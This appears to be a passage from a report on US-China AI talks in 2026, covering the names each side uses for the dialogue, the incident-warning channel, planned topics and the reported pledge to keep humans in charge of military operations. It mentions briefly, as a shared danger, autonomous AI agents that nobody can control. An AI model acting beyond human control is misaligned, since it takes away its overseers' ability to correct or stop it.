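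At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name doesn't mean that the talks are about the kind of system MIRI wants to ban.

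The US-China AI talks focus on dangers the two countries share. Bessent said future talks could cover autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. In November, Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

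By 17 November, with the next round of talks due that month, public statements still hadn't explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which were bad enough to pass on.

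Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. No written statement from the talks included this. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

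A limit on training looks a long way off. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said he and Xi both wanted AI regulations. But Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. None of the subjects announced for the dialogue concerns how either government uses AI on its own citizens.
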